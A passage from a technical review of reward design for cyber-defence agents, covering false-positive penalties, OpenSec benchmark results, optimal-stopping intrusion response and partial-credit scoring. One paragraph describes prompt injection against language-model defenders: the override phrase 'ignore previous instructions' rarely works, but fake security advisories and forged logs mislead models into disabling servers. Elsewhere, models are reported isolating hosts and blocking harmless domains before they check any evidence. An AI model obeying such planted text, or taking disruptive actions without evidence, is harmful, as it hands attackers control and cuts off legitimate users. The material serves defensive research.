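The alternative to a flat penalty on every action is to penalize the agent only when the machine was clean. For a penalty of the same size, this is more lenient. If acting on a compromised machine gains 1, a flat penalty of 0.5 makes acting worthwhile only when the probability of compromise exceeds one half, whereas a penalty of 0.5 for mistakes alone lowers that threshold to one third. A flat penalty larger than the gain also stops the agent from acting even when it is certain the machine is compromised, which a penalty for mistakes alone never does.

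Penalising only mistakes means the agent receives no penalty for correct containment, however disruptive it is. If resetting one account and isolating a whole server would both stop the attack, the agent has no reason to prefer the reset, even though isolation cuts users off from the server. Applying this penalty also requires knowing the machine's true state, which is available in a simulator but which a security team may never learn. A flat penalty per action requires only a record of the action, but it treats a busy server and an idle test machine the same unless the designer sets separate penalties.

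### Low, high and capped penalties

A penalty can easily favour a useless policy. In one example, a network has ten machines, two of which are compromised, and an alert indicates a 70% chance that one machine is compromised. Containing a compromised machine earns 1 point.

| Penalty per wrong containment | Contain all ten | Contain the suspect | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.2 | +0.67 | 0 |
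| 0.5 | −2 | +0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5, capped at 1 in total | +1 | +0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | −38 | −0.8 | 0 |

The best policy is to shut down the whole network under the low penalty and to ignore a machine that is probably compromised under the high one. Only the uncapped penalty of 0.5 favours containing just the suspected machine.

The cap turns a reasonable penalty into a poor one. After the agent's first two mistakes, the other six add no penalty, so it has no reason to avoid containing everything. Designers understandably use caps because a few terrible episodes can otherwise dominate the training signal, but a cap removes the penalty for further mistakes when disruption is worst.

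### OpenSec

OpenSec, the simulator in which Barnes trained a 4-billion-parameter model, applies such a reward to language-model agents. The defender has up to 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, and it can isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account. Every episode contains a real attack. The attacker, a second language model that must follow a fixed sequence of stages, starts with phishing and moves on to using stolen credentials, lateral movement, data access and attempted exfiltration.

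The reward has four parts:

- Attribution: +1 for each detail of the incident the agent identifies correctly, −0.5 for each it leaves unknown.
- Containment: +1 for each correct action, −0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap.
- Injection safety: −2 each time the agent acts on text that the attacker planted to mislead it.
- Efficiency: −0.1 per step.

The OpenSec (2026) leaderboard lists a cap of 1 point on false-positive penalties for each type of action. A third wrong isolation therefore loses the agent only the 0.1 points deducted for the step. Including that deduction, an action breaks even if it has a 40% chance of being correct, and this threshold falls to 10% after two mistakes of the same type. There is no penalty for missing the attack.

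Barnes wanted to penalize wrong containment more than inaction, because isolating the wrong server can take a business offline. Security teams apply the same priority when they train junior analysts. If the penalty for wrong containment were too small, the best policy would be to contain everything. He deliberately left out a penalty for missed attacks so he could measure whether agents choose the right targets, and he planned to add one later in training. He did not test other penalty sizes.

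Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each and has published two sets of results. One version of the paper reports each model's average reward and its error rate, the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest reward, 3.46, and the highest error rate, 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest reward, 2.76, and the lowest error rate, 72%. Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 had average rewards of 3.35 and 2.99. The error rates in the other set are much lower, ranging from 45% for Sonnet 4.5 to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than Sonnet 4.5 in both sets.

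Barnes attributes the more careless model's higher score to the cap and the lack of a penalty for missed attacks. In principle, these together allow a model that contains everything to earn a high reward, but they do not explain these scores. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1.23 wrong actions per episode and never made more than three, so the cap can rarely have applied. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.15 and never made more than two, so the cap never applied to it. These figures also don't fit Barnes's description of models that trigger nearly every containment action available. A penalty for missed attacks would have widened the gap in scores, since Sonnet 4.5 contained 85% of the correct targets and GPT-5.2 contained 97%.

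The break-even rule explains the result better. In the second set, GPT-5.2 made 0.45 wrong containments for every correct one, so about 69% of its actions were right. That is far above the threshold, and each action earned about

$$0.69 \times 1 - 0.31 \times 0.5 \approx 0.53$$

points before the step cost. A model with this accuracy gains by acting more often. With a penalty of 5, each action would have lost about 0.86 points and the cautious model would have come out ahead. GPT-5.2 also finished sooner, which was worth about a quarter of a point.

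### Later OpenSec runs

Barnes extended the comparison to eight models in a post, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). The fourth column below is the error rate among episodes in which the model acted (the third column divided by the second).

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Error rate when it acted | Wrong actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
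| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 0.69 |

Sonnet 4.5 looks restrained mainly because it often contained nothing. In 15 of its 40 episodes, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and filed a report without taking any containment action, and the attacker reached exfiltration in all 15. When it did act, it was about as accurate as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Codex was the most accurate model by the last column, but it would rank fourth by the share of episodes with a mistake.

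The newer Claude models made mistakes in more episodes than Sonnet 4.5, so better models did not necessarily show more restraint. OpenSec's published results cover eight models, all now out of date. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk snapshots from ten compromised cloud machines and found the opposite weakness. The models reliably found problems that alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that raised no alerts, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine.

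Some of the false positives in OpenSec came from actions that GPT-5.2 took repeatedly, often before looking for evidence about the targets. It isolated the host typically used for lateral movement and blocked harmless billing and personnel domains. The attacker caused other false positives by planting misleading text. Crude instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but fake security advisories and forged log entries misled the models in 15% to 45% of episodes. An attacker who can do this can disable a server without breaking it, by getting the defender to take it offline.

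### What the small training trial found

Barnes trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on this reward. The model took containment actions in 75% of episodes and made a mistake in 70%. It contained only 47.5% of the correct targets and submitted a report in a quarter of episodes. *Frontier security agents lack restraint* attributes this to the reward, under which the model learned to act more often and collect the bonuses despite the capped penalties.

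This is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it, because Barnes compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5 and gives no results for the same model before training. He concludes from one set of Sonnet 4.5 figures that training made the model act less often, and from another that it made the model act more often, though the trained model's results are the same in both comparisons.

His main proposal is to reward agents for checking evidence about a target before they contain it. The eight-model results give some reason to doubt this approach. Sonnet 4.6 had trusted evidence for 72% of its containment actions, the highest share of any model, but still made a mistake in 92.5% of episodes. An agent could also learn to run a cursory log search and then do what it would have done anyway. None of his proposals removes the cap.

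### A larger penalty that training cancels out

If an agent is too careless, the obvious remedy is a larger penalty. Canale tried this with the alert-triage model that closed more unseen attacks after reinforcement learning than before it. For each alert, the model could close it, send it for review or call it malicious. Leaving aside smaller terms for the evidence it cited, the reward was:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
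|---|---|---|
| Close | −1 | +1 |
| Send for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If $p$ is the probability of an attack, closing has an expected reward of $1 - 2p$ and review has an expected reward of $0.5p$, so closing is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 40%. Few security teams would knowingly adopt that rule. Review is meant for doubtful cases, but it is the best choice only in the very narrow range between 40% and 50%.

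Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack alert by five should have lowered the closing threshold to about 15%. In two runs with the larger penalty, the model wrongly closed 43% and 70% of attack alerts of unseen types. With the original penalty, the rates for the same two seeds were 57% and 68%.

Part of the reason is that GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. If a share $q$ of the attempts close an attack and the rest send it for review, each closure receives an advantage of

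$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The penalty has dropped out of the formula. When half the attempts close an alert for a real attack, a closure gets −1 whether the designer set the penalty at 1, 5 or 500. With the same split on a harmless alert, a closure gets +1. If the model cannot tell the two kinds of alert apart and never tries the third verdict, training pushes it towards closing alerts whenever fewer than half of them are attacks, regardless of the designer's break-even point.

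The size of the penalty still matters somewhat in groups that contain all three verdicts. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in a run gave the model anything to learn from, so these results come from few updates. Canale treats the 40% incentive as a hypothesis about why closures increased, but cannot test it directly because the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.9.

### False alerts on a simulated ship

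Few experiments train agents with deliberate false alerts. One set uses IPMSRL, a simulator of the system that controls a ship's machinery, such as its propulsion and chilled water. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulator. The defender can contain a component, which stops the infection from spreading but takes the component out of operation. It can then eradicate the infection and return the component to service.

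The reward penalizes agents for containing a component that is not infected. It also penalizes each action, and this penalty grows with the severity of the infection, which encourages early treatment. Agents receive +1 for a win, which requires that no component is still infected or contained, so they have to undo their false positives before they can win. Agents trained without the action penalties and the win bonus still won almost every episode but took about 10 steps, compared with 3.2 for agents trained on the full reward. The experiment removed both terms together, so it doesn't show which of them made the agents efficient.

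At that stage, the simulator could miss infections but did not raise false alerts. In *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) added false alerts and delays at three levels of difficulty. They trained each type of agent for 2.5 million steps on four random seeds.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert, per component per step | 0 | 1% | 3% |
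| Alert on an infected component, per step | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Delay for the four earliest attack stages | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Delay for the next four stages | 0 steps | 0 steps | 1 step |
| Chance that a defensive action works | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Score: scripted defender | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Score: plain PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| Score: PPO with action masking | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |

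Plain PPO did worse than a scripted defender with a short list of rules at every level. In the hard setting, two changes to training together helped a great deal. A curriculum, in which the agent practised on the easy and medium settings first, raised the score to −0.569. Adding action masking, which blocks certain actions outright, raised it to 0.137, well above the scripted defender but still far below the agent's score in the easy setting.

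One of the masks stops the agent from containing or cleaning a component that has no alert. This rules out a class of false positives without a penalty, so the agent doesn't have to learn to avoid them. It also prevents the agent from acting on a correct suspicion that a component is infected when the alert is late or missing. The masks have to stay in place when the agent is in use.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the scripted defender failed in the hard setting because it could not tell false alerts from real ones, while the trained agents may have learned which to prioritise. The experiment can't confirm this, because missed alerts, delays and failed actions all became worse together. The paper also reports only the total reward, not how many healthy components each agent contained.

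Even the hard setting is easy by Axelsson's standards. In a network of 20 components with one infected, the detectors would raise on average 0.75 real alerts and 0.57 false ones per step, so more than half of all alerts would be real.

### What false alarms cost

A false alert does less harm than a wrongful isolation, but it still takes up staff attention. When Axelsson looked for research on how many false alarms people tolerate, he found none for computer security and turned to studies of power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. Security staff call this alert fatigue. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) lists alert fatigue among the results of false positives, along with the accidental isolation of legitimate users and the eventual abandonment of the tool. It estimates that false positives take up thousands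 of staff hours in a large organisation. These findings do not give designers a measured value for $c$.

Canale gives analysts a budget of ten false positives a day instead of penalizing each alarm. In a simulated company with 200 staff, simple detection rules caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Within a budget of 100, they caught 1%. A system that combined weak signals about the same person or machine, and gave less weight to rules that fire often, caught 49% within a budget of ten. Another system, which also made exceptions for rules that fire on routine activity and spread suspicion between linked people and machines, caught 71%. When the company was ten times larger, a third such system caught 32% within the same budget, down from 62%, because each attack competed with more noise. These simulated results are best cases, and on real login records from a single source,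 Canale's systems found the intruders within the budget only once.

A constant penalty per false alarm also seems wrong under an alarm budget, because each additional false alarm tends to do more harm. The third of the day wastes a few minutes, but the fiftieth may prevent analysts from investigating a real attack. Under OpenSec's cap, however, further false alarms add no penalty once the total reaches the cap.

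Language models can remove many false alarms, but they can also dismiss real attacks. In Canale's tests, two Gemini models cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3 and closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. They lost roughly one attack for every three or four false alarms removed, which is worthwhile only if missing an attack does less harm than a few wasted investigations. Almost no attacks were lost when a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and the system combined signals better beforehand, with false alarms at 5.8 a day.

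*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, takes the view that a missed attack is much worse, because a false alarm wastes time but does no direct security harm. It combines the detection rate $D$ with the share of false alarms correctly rejected, $J$, and gives detection far more weight. The standard formula with that weighting is

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,D\,J}{9J + D}$$

Experienced analysts detect about 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, for a score of about 0.86. An agent that catches every attack but wrongly escalates 60% of harmless alerts would score 0.87. That false positive rate may be acceptable if a person reads each alert next, but it would be disastrous if the agent isolated a machine each time.

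Good results on sorting alerts don't carry over to containment. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 attacks in a set of 100 alerts and rejected 46 of the 50 false alarms, but the same model made wrong containments in at least 45% of OpenSec episodes. If one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, rather than half, only about 1% of the alerts the model flagged would be attacks at the same accuracy.

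Agents can also make the opposite error and dismiss many real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and had them either dismiss or escalate each one. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common methods they used to organise their reasoning. They often treated an empty search result as proof that an alert was harmless, although it showed only that one search had found nothing.

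Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and uses a separate agent to challenge each proposed decision. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, up from 8.5–14.0%. Its scores imply only about a dozen false alarms, so nearly all of the extra escalations were real attacks. However, the test was easier than it looks, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and fired on no harmless activity in the sample. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have missed just 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

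## Rewards for deciding when to act

The break-even rule for false positives treats containment as a single decision based on the current evidence, but a defender can usually also wait. Another 30 seconds of logs may show whether an alert is genuine, though if it is, the attacker will have had 30 more seconds in the network. The reward therefore has to put a number on both the needless disruption to users from acting too early and the added damage from acting too late.

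Deciding when to act is an optimal stopping problem. At each step, the decision-maker either continues and receives that step's reward, or stops and receives a final reward. In the simplest security version, continuing means keeping a service running, and stopping means cutting off outside access.

### Quickest change detection

Statisticians studied this trade-off long before anyone trained cyber agents, in a problem called quickest change detection. An observer receives a stream of measurements whose distribution changes at an unknown time, for example because a machine develops a fault. The observer has to raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it.

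In 1963, the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a version in which the change has the same chance of starting at every step until it happens. If the change comes at step $I$ and the alarm at step $\tau$, the observer minimises

$$P(\tau < I) + c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\tau - I,\ 0)\big]$$

The first term is the probability of a false alarm. The second is the average delay multiplied by $c$, the weight of one step of delay relative to one false alarm. The best rule is to track the probability that the change has already happened and raise the alarm when that probability reaches a fixed threshold.

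### One action and four numbers

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, turned this trade-off into a reward for a defensive agent. Their defender can do only one thing, which is to block all outside traffic at the company's gateway. That ends any intrusion but also cuts off every client. An intrusion starts with a probability of 20% at each step. The defender receives:

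- +100 for blocking during an intrusion
- −100 for blocking before one has started
- +10 for each step of service
- −100 for each step in which it lets an intrusion continue

Service also continues during an intrusion, so each of those steps brings −90 in total. Suppose the intrusion is under way from step 6:

| Defender blocks at step | Service before the intrusion | Steps under intrusion | Blocking | Total |
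|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +20 | 0 | −100 | −80 |
| 5 | +40 | 0 | −100 | −60 |
| 6 | +50 | 0 | +100 | +150 |
| 7 | +50 | −90 | +100 | +60 |
| 8 | +50 | −180 | +100 | −30 |
| 9 | +50 | −270 | +100 | −120 |

Blocking one step early is therefore worse than blocking two steps late but better than blocking three steps late. Apart from the service reward, this is Shiryaev's criterion with $c = 90/200 = 0.45$.

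### From the rewards to a threshold

Let $b$ be the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way. If nothing after the current step mattered, blocking would bring $100b - 100(1-b) = 200b - 100$ on average, and continuing would bring $10 - 100b$. Blocking is at least as good when

$$200b - 100 \ge 10 - 100b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b \ge \frac{110}{300} \approx 0.37$$

If the loss for blocking early rises from 100 to 500, the condition becomes $600b - 500 \ge 10 - 100b$, and the threshold doubles to about 0.73.

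This calculation treats waiting as if the episode ended one step later with nothing more to pay. In fact the defender still has to block at some point and may still do so too early. A simple way to include the future is to compare blocking now with blocking one step later. If an intrusion is under way, waiting loses 90 points. If not, waiting earns 10 points of service, and there is a 20% chance that an intrusion starts in the meantime, which turns a loss of 100 into a gain of 100. Waiting is then worth $10 + 0.2 \times 200 = 50$ points, so the defender should block when

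$$90\,b \ge 50\,(1-b) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b \ge \frac{50}{140} \approx 0.357$$

Hammar and Stadler computed the exact threshold for a small example and also got 0.357. In that example, each step produces 0 to 4 alerts without an intrusion and 0 to 5 with one, and every count in the range is equally likely. A count of 5 proves there is an intrusion, and any other count slightly lowers the belief that there is one. But the constant risk of a new intrusion raises that belief by more, so once it reaches the threshold, it never falls back below it.

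With an early-stop loss of 500, waiting on a quiet network is worth $10 + 0.2 \times 600 = 130$ points, so the threshold in the same example is $130/220 \approx 0.59$. The one-step threshold of 0.73 is much too high because it treats the risk of blocking early as avoided by waiting, when waiting only postpones it.

More informative alerts raise the threshold. If the defender could learn from the next set of logs that the network is clean, it might keep serving clients for a long time. The comparison above leaves out that possibility, so 0.357 is the lowest possible threshold with the original rewards and a 20% start rate.

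### Why the best policy is a threshold

Hammar and Stadler proved that some threshold is optimal whatever the alerts look like. Their proof starts with any fixed plan, such as "wait for two steps, then block". The plan's expected reward is the average of what it earns if an intrusion is under way and what it earns if not, weighted by $b$ and $1-b$, so it forms a straight line when plotted against $b$. The best achievable reward at each belief is the highest of these lines, which forms a convex (upward-bending) curve.

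Blocking immediately is itself one of the lines, $200b - 100$. The curve can never lie below it, and a convex curve can touch a line that it never crosses only along one unbroken stretch. When $b = 1$, blocking earns 100, while waiting brings −90 now and at most 100 later. Blocking is therefore best at certainty, so the stretch runs from some threshold $\alpha^*$ all the way up to 1:

$$\text{block if } b \ge \alpha^*, \qquad \text{otherwise continue}$$

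The main attraction of the stopping formulation is that someone who runs the network can read the whole policy as one number, a threshold on the probability of an intrusion. They can ask whether a 40% chance of an intrusion justifies cutting off every client, and work out how the threshold moves when a cost changes. A CAGE 2 policy has thousands of weights and can't be inspected this way. But the threshold is only as good as the belief it applies to, which again requires a model of attacks and alerts.

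### Learning the threshold from measured alerts

To get realistic alerts, Hammar and Stadler emulated a network of 31 components, including servers and the gateway, with clients using its services. They recorded alerts and login attempts over 11,000 steps of 30 seconds each, or about 92 hours. They then trained the defender with PPO in a simulator that drew its alert counts from these measurements.

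The two attackers ran the same sequence of scans, password guessing and exploits, except that the noisy one scanned ports and the stealthy one used a ping scan, which sets off fewer alerts. The agents received the step number and running totals of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, but not the belief.

Both trained policies scored close to an ideal defender that knows when the intrusion starts, and far better than two simple rules. Always blocking at step 6 was too early in 50% of episodes, and blocking at the first alert was too early in 80%. The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the stated model, in which an intrusion has a 20% chance of starting at each step, so only about a third of episodes should still be free of intrusion at step 6. Both rules are weak baselines, since the first doesn't use the alerts and the second doesn't account for how many of them are harmless.

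The agents learned something close to a threshold. They blocked with high probability once the total number of alerts passed about 130, and severe alerts counted most. The policy trained against the stealthy attacker had a lower alert threshold and more often acted too early.

A running total works here partly because attacks come quickly. With a 20% chance of an intrusion every 30 seconds, one occurs after two and a half minutes on average. Over a quiet week, harmless alerts alone would push the total past 130 many times over, so an operator could not copy that threshold to a real network.

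### Several measures in a fixed order

Blocking the gateway is a drastic response to a stolen password. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2022), Hammar and Stadler let the defender take up to three measures in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, drop traffic from suspicious addresses, and block the gateway. A novice attacker gives up after one measure, an experienced one after two, and an expert after three. An intrusion now has a 1% chance of starting at each step.

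The reward is smaller and has no explicit penalty for acting early. Each step of service earns 1 point, and each step under intrusion loses 10 points divided by the number of measures needed. A measure taken during an intrusion earns $50/(4l)$, where $l$ is the number of measures left, and one taken on a quiet network earns nothing. These are the values for the expert attacker, with the threshold that would follow if nothing after the current step mattered:

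| Measure | Measures left | Reward during an intrusion | One-step threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke certificates | 3 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Drop suspicious traffic | 2 | 6.3 | 0.10 |
| Block the gateway | 1 | 12.5 | 0.06 |

Hammar and Stadler proved that in the full problem each measure has its own threshold, and the thresholds never fall as the defender moves down the list. The proof assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, which they considered reasonable given their measurements. Taken literally, the last column implies the opposite order, with the most disruptive measure used soonest. The orders differ because blocking the gateway ends the episode. On a quiet network, that loses about 100 further steps of service on average, which the reward for a single step does not include.

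Knowing that the optimal policy is a short list of thresholds also makes training easier, because the T-SPSA algorithm has at most three numbers to learn. It shifts all the thresholds slightly at random, runs one episode with that shift and one with the opposite shift, and moves towards whichever scored better. PPO also found near-optimal policies within an hour of training, though more slowly than T-SPSA, so the threshold structure speeds up learning but isn't essential to it.

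Against all three attackers, the learned policies stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely took their last defensive measure before one began. They beat both a rule that acts on any alert and Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, when it dropped traffic according to its own recommendations. The Snort comparison depends on Hammar and Stadler's choice to count 100 dropped packets as one defensive measure. Scores in the emulated network were close to those in the simulator, though each test there had only five episodes.

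T-SPSA also beat Shiryaev's method, which used a single threshold of 0.75. Hammar and Stadler attribute this to T-SPSA's use of several thresholds, but that can explain the result only for the two attackers that require more than one defensive measure.

### Fixed attackers and assumed costs

They trained a separate policy for each attacker and built into the problem the number of measures needed to stop that attacker, but a real defender does not know whether it faces a novice or an expert. Measures in their model also count equally whenever the defender takes them, so revoking certificates an hour before the attack does as much to stop it as revoking them during it.

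Each attacker follows a fixed script and does not adapt to the defender's threshold. A real attacker could learn to keep its alerts just below that threshold. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) trained the attacker and defender against each other and showed that the best strategies still have threshold properties. The policy can therefore keep its readable form against an attacker that adapts, although the right threshold depends on whether the attacker does so.

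An episode contains at most one intrusion and ends with the last measure, so the defender never has to decide when to reopen the gateway. In the original model, the defender loses 100 points for an unnecessary block, whether it cuts clients off for a minute or a day. Hammar and Stadler do not explain the sizes of their rewards, and the move from 0.37 to 0.73 shows how much depends on them.

In the 2022 model, the defender also decides when to act but not what to do. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) lets the defender of an emulated water-tank plant choose among several resets. The defender loses 2 points for resetting a computer. It loses 1.5 points per step for each computer the attacker has broken into, rising to 3.5 once the attacker has learned from that computer how to control the tanks.

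Their comparison includes a threshold rule that weighs the expected cost of the current step against the cost of a reset. If its threshold is exactly 2, it never resets a computer at the 1.5 stage, even when it is certain of the break-in and two more steps of intrusion would cost more than the reset. A PPO agent that received an estimated belief and learned from whole episodes beat this rule against all three attackers in simulation. In the emulated plant, it came close to an agent trained with full knowledge of the network's state. A threshold rule is therefore not enough if its threshold ignores future costs. The attackers were scripted, though one switched targets after a reset, and every action took effect immediately.

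### Paying for more evidence

In all these models, the defender gets new evidence just by waiting. Real defenders can also spend effort to get it, for instance by searching a machine before isolating it. *Gather or Act?* (Ruzbahani, 2026) studies the choice between investigating first and acting immediately in a simulated chemical plant whose sensor readings have frozen. The cause is either a failed network link, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or a failed module, which takes about an hour. Choosing the wrong repair may let the plant drift into an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and would show which of the two has failed.

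One way to score the options is to run each one in the simulator from the same moment and compare the losses. Every run then has the same true cause, and the correct repair is nearly always among the options, so tracing the link seems to waste two minutes. Scored this way, gathering evidence was the best choice in only about 1% of all decisions. Ruzbahani then ran each option under both possible causes and weighted the results by how likely the defender believed each cause to be. With this method, gathering evidence was best in 15.5% of the decisions where the two causes were hard to tell apart.

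An agent rewarded according to the true state can still learn how much to rely on evidence if it meets both causes often enough, because the reward is right on average. Ruzbahani shows that, under certain assumptions, true-state and belief-weighted scores have the same average, but belief-weighted scores are less noisy. In a test set weighted towards difficult cases, a decision rule trained on belief-weighted scores had 11% lower regret, which measures how much worse a decision is than the best available option. In the ordinary mix of cases, the two methods did about equally well. The incidents were faults rather than attacks, and an attacker who forges evidence would break the method's assumptions.

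### Language models that start after the alarm

Recent work on language-model defenders mostly starts after an attack has been detected, so the agent no longer decides whether to act, and its objective is to recover quickly. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), an early example, reports recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of much larger models. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) minimise the total minutes that the response actions take, and report recovery up to 23% faster. Their model reads logs directly and predicts the effects of its own actions, so it doesn't need a hand-built simulator.

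Delay returns to the objective in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026). The cost of repairing one machine includes a charge for the others that have to wait, which depends on their importance and their place in the queue. Suppose three machines have importance 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each repair takes 10 minutes, and the delay charge has its full weight. Starting with the most important machine costs

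$$10 \times (1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3) = 22$$

whereas starting with the second most important costs 26. This objective can tell an agent where to begin, but not whether the evidence justifies beginning.

A threshold for acting reappears in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), though not one on the probability of an attack. The language model proposes three actions and predicts how much longer recovery will take after each. If $T_i$ is the prediction for action $i$ and $\bar T$ the average, the consistency of the proposals is

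$$\lambda = \exp\Big(-\frac{0.9}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(T_i - \bar T)^2\Big)$$

The system acts only if $\lambda$ is above 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 remaining steps give a $\lambda$ of 0.82, so it does not act and instead requests feedback, for example from an expert or a test in a replica of the network.

On 25 recorded incidents, the system took an average of 12.02 actions to recover, compared with 16.21 for the best of three larger models, all now outdated. Without the option to hold back, the share of actions that made no progress rose from 2% to 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

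Hammar and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of bad proposals would get through, provided that new incidents resemble the ones used for calibration. Unlike a threshold based on an action's consequences, this one is the same whether the action resets one password or shuts down a factory. Three predictions that agree can also all be wrong. To decide for itself whether an incident has begun, such an agent would also need a penalty for responding to false alarms, which none of these recovery objectives includes.

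## Partial credit for detecting part of an attack

Real intrusions have stages, and a defender usually notices some and misses others. A stopping problem leaves this out, because it models an intrusion only as under way or not. Partial credit rewards the agent for the stages it handled. An agent that never stops a whole attack can then still learn which of its attempts came close. But the designer has to decide how much to reward the agent for noticing a stolen password if the attacker then gets away with the data.

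### Three defenders and one attack

Suppose that an attack on a company has five stages. The attacker obtains a password through a phishing email, logs in with it, moves to a file server, opens the customer records, and copies them out of the network. The stages cause losses of 1, 4, 10, 25 and 60 points, or 100 in total. Three defenders face this attack:

- A detects the phishing and resets the account, which ends the attack.
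- B detects the login, the move to the server and the access to the records, but stops nothing.
- C detects only the theft, too late to prevent it.

Here are four ways to score them. The third gives the stages weights from 1 to 5 and divides by the total of 15.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome (1 if no data leaves) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of stages detected | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
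| Weights rising with stage | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Loss prevented, in points | 99 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring by the share of stages detected ranks B well above A, although B lost everything and A lost almost nothing. Giving later stages more weight because they are more dangerous makes the ranking worse, since A then comes last, behind a defender that noticed nothing until the data was leaving.

A ranks first on both final outcome and loss prevented, but the two measures differ when a defender stops the attack late. A defender that stops it after the attacker has opened the records still scores 1 for the outcome but prevents only 60 points of loss.

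Neither of these two scores distinguishes B from C, and B is clearly more useful if a person reads its alerts. Suppose that an analyst has a 50% chance of ending the attack after each alert, before the next stage begins. B's three alerts then prevent an average loss of

$$0.5 \times 95 + 0.25 \times 85 + 0.125 \times 60 \approx 76$$

points, while C's alert still prevents none. This suggests a principled size for partial credit: the chance that someone acts in time, multiplied by the loss that is still avoidable. Taken alone, an alert about the login is worth 47.5 points, one about the records 30, and one about the completed theft 0. On this reasoning, credit for an alert should fall as the attack advances.

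"Loss prevented" is hard to measure because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A simulator can rerun the same attack without the defender, but on a real network, nobody knows whether the attacker would ever have used the password that A reset.

### How ExCyTIn-Bench scores an unfinished investigation

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit to language-model agents that investigate attacks after they happen. The team ran eight multi-stage attacks in a Microsoft cloud network set up for a fictional company, and collected the logs in 57 tables. The agent searches these tables with database queries and then submits an answer, but it can't change anything on the network.

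The questions come from graphs, one for each attack, that link every alert to the accounts, machines, addresses and other entities it mentions. A language model wrote each question from a pair of alerts, starting from one and asking for an entity connected to the other. The shortest path between the two alerts supplies a reference solution, and the entities along it are the intermediate findings. This gave 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test set.

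A correct final answer scores 1, whatever route the agent took. If the answer is wrong, the scoring program works backwards through the model solution and checks whether the submitted text contains each intermediate finding. The last finding before the answer adds 0.4, the one before that 0.16, then 0.064, and so on. For a solution with $n$ steps, the partial score is

$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} 0.4^{\,j}\, c_{n-j}$$

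where $c_i$ is 1 if the submission contains the finding from step $i$ and 0 if it does not. However long the solution, the total stays below

$$\frac{0.4}{1-0.4} \approx 0.67$$

so a complete set of clues never scores as much as the answer. Most questions leave less room than this. In 413 of the 589, the path has three links and passes through only one intermediate entity, so partial credit is normally 0.4 or nothing. Another 46 have a single link and no intermediate entity at all.

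Only the submission counts. An agent that uses up its 25 steps without answering scores 0, even if it has found every clue.

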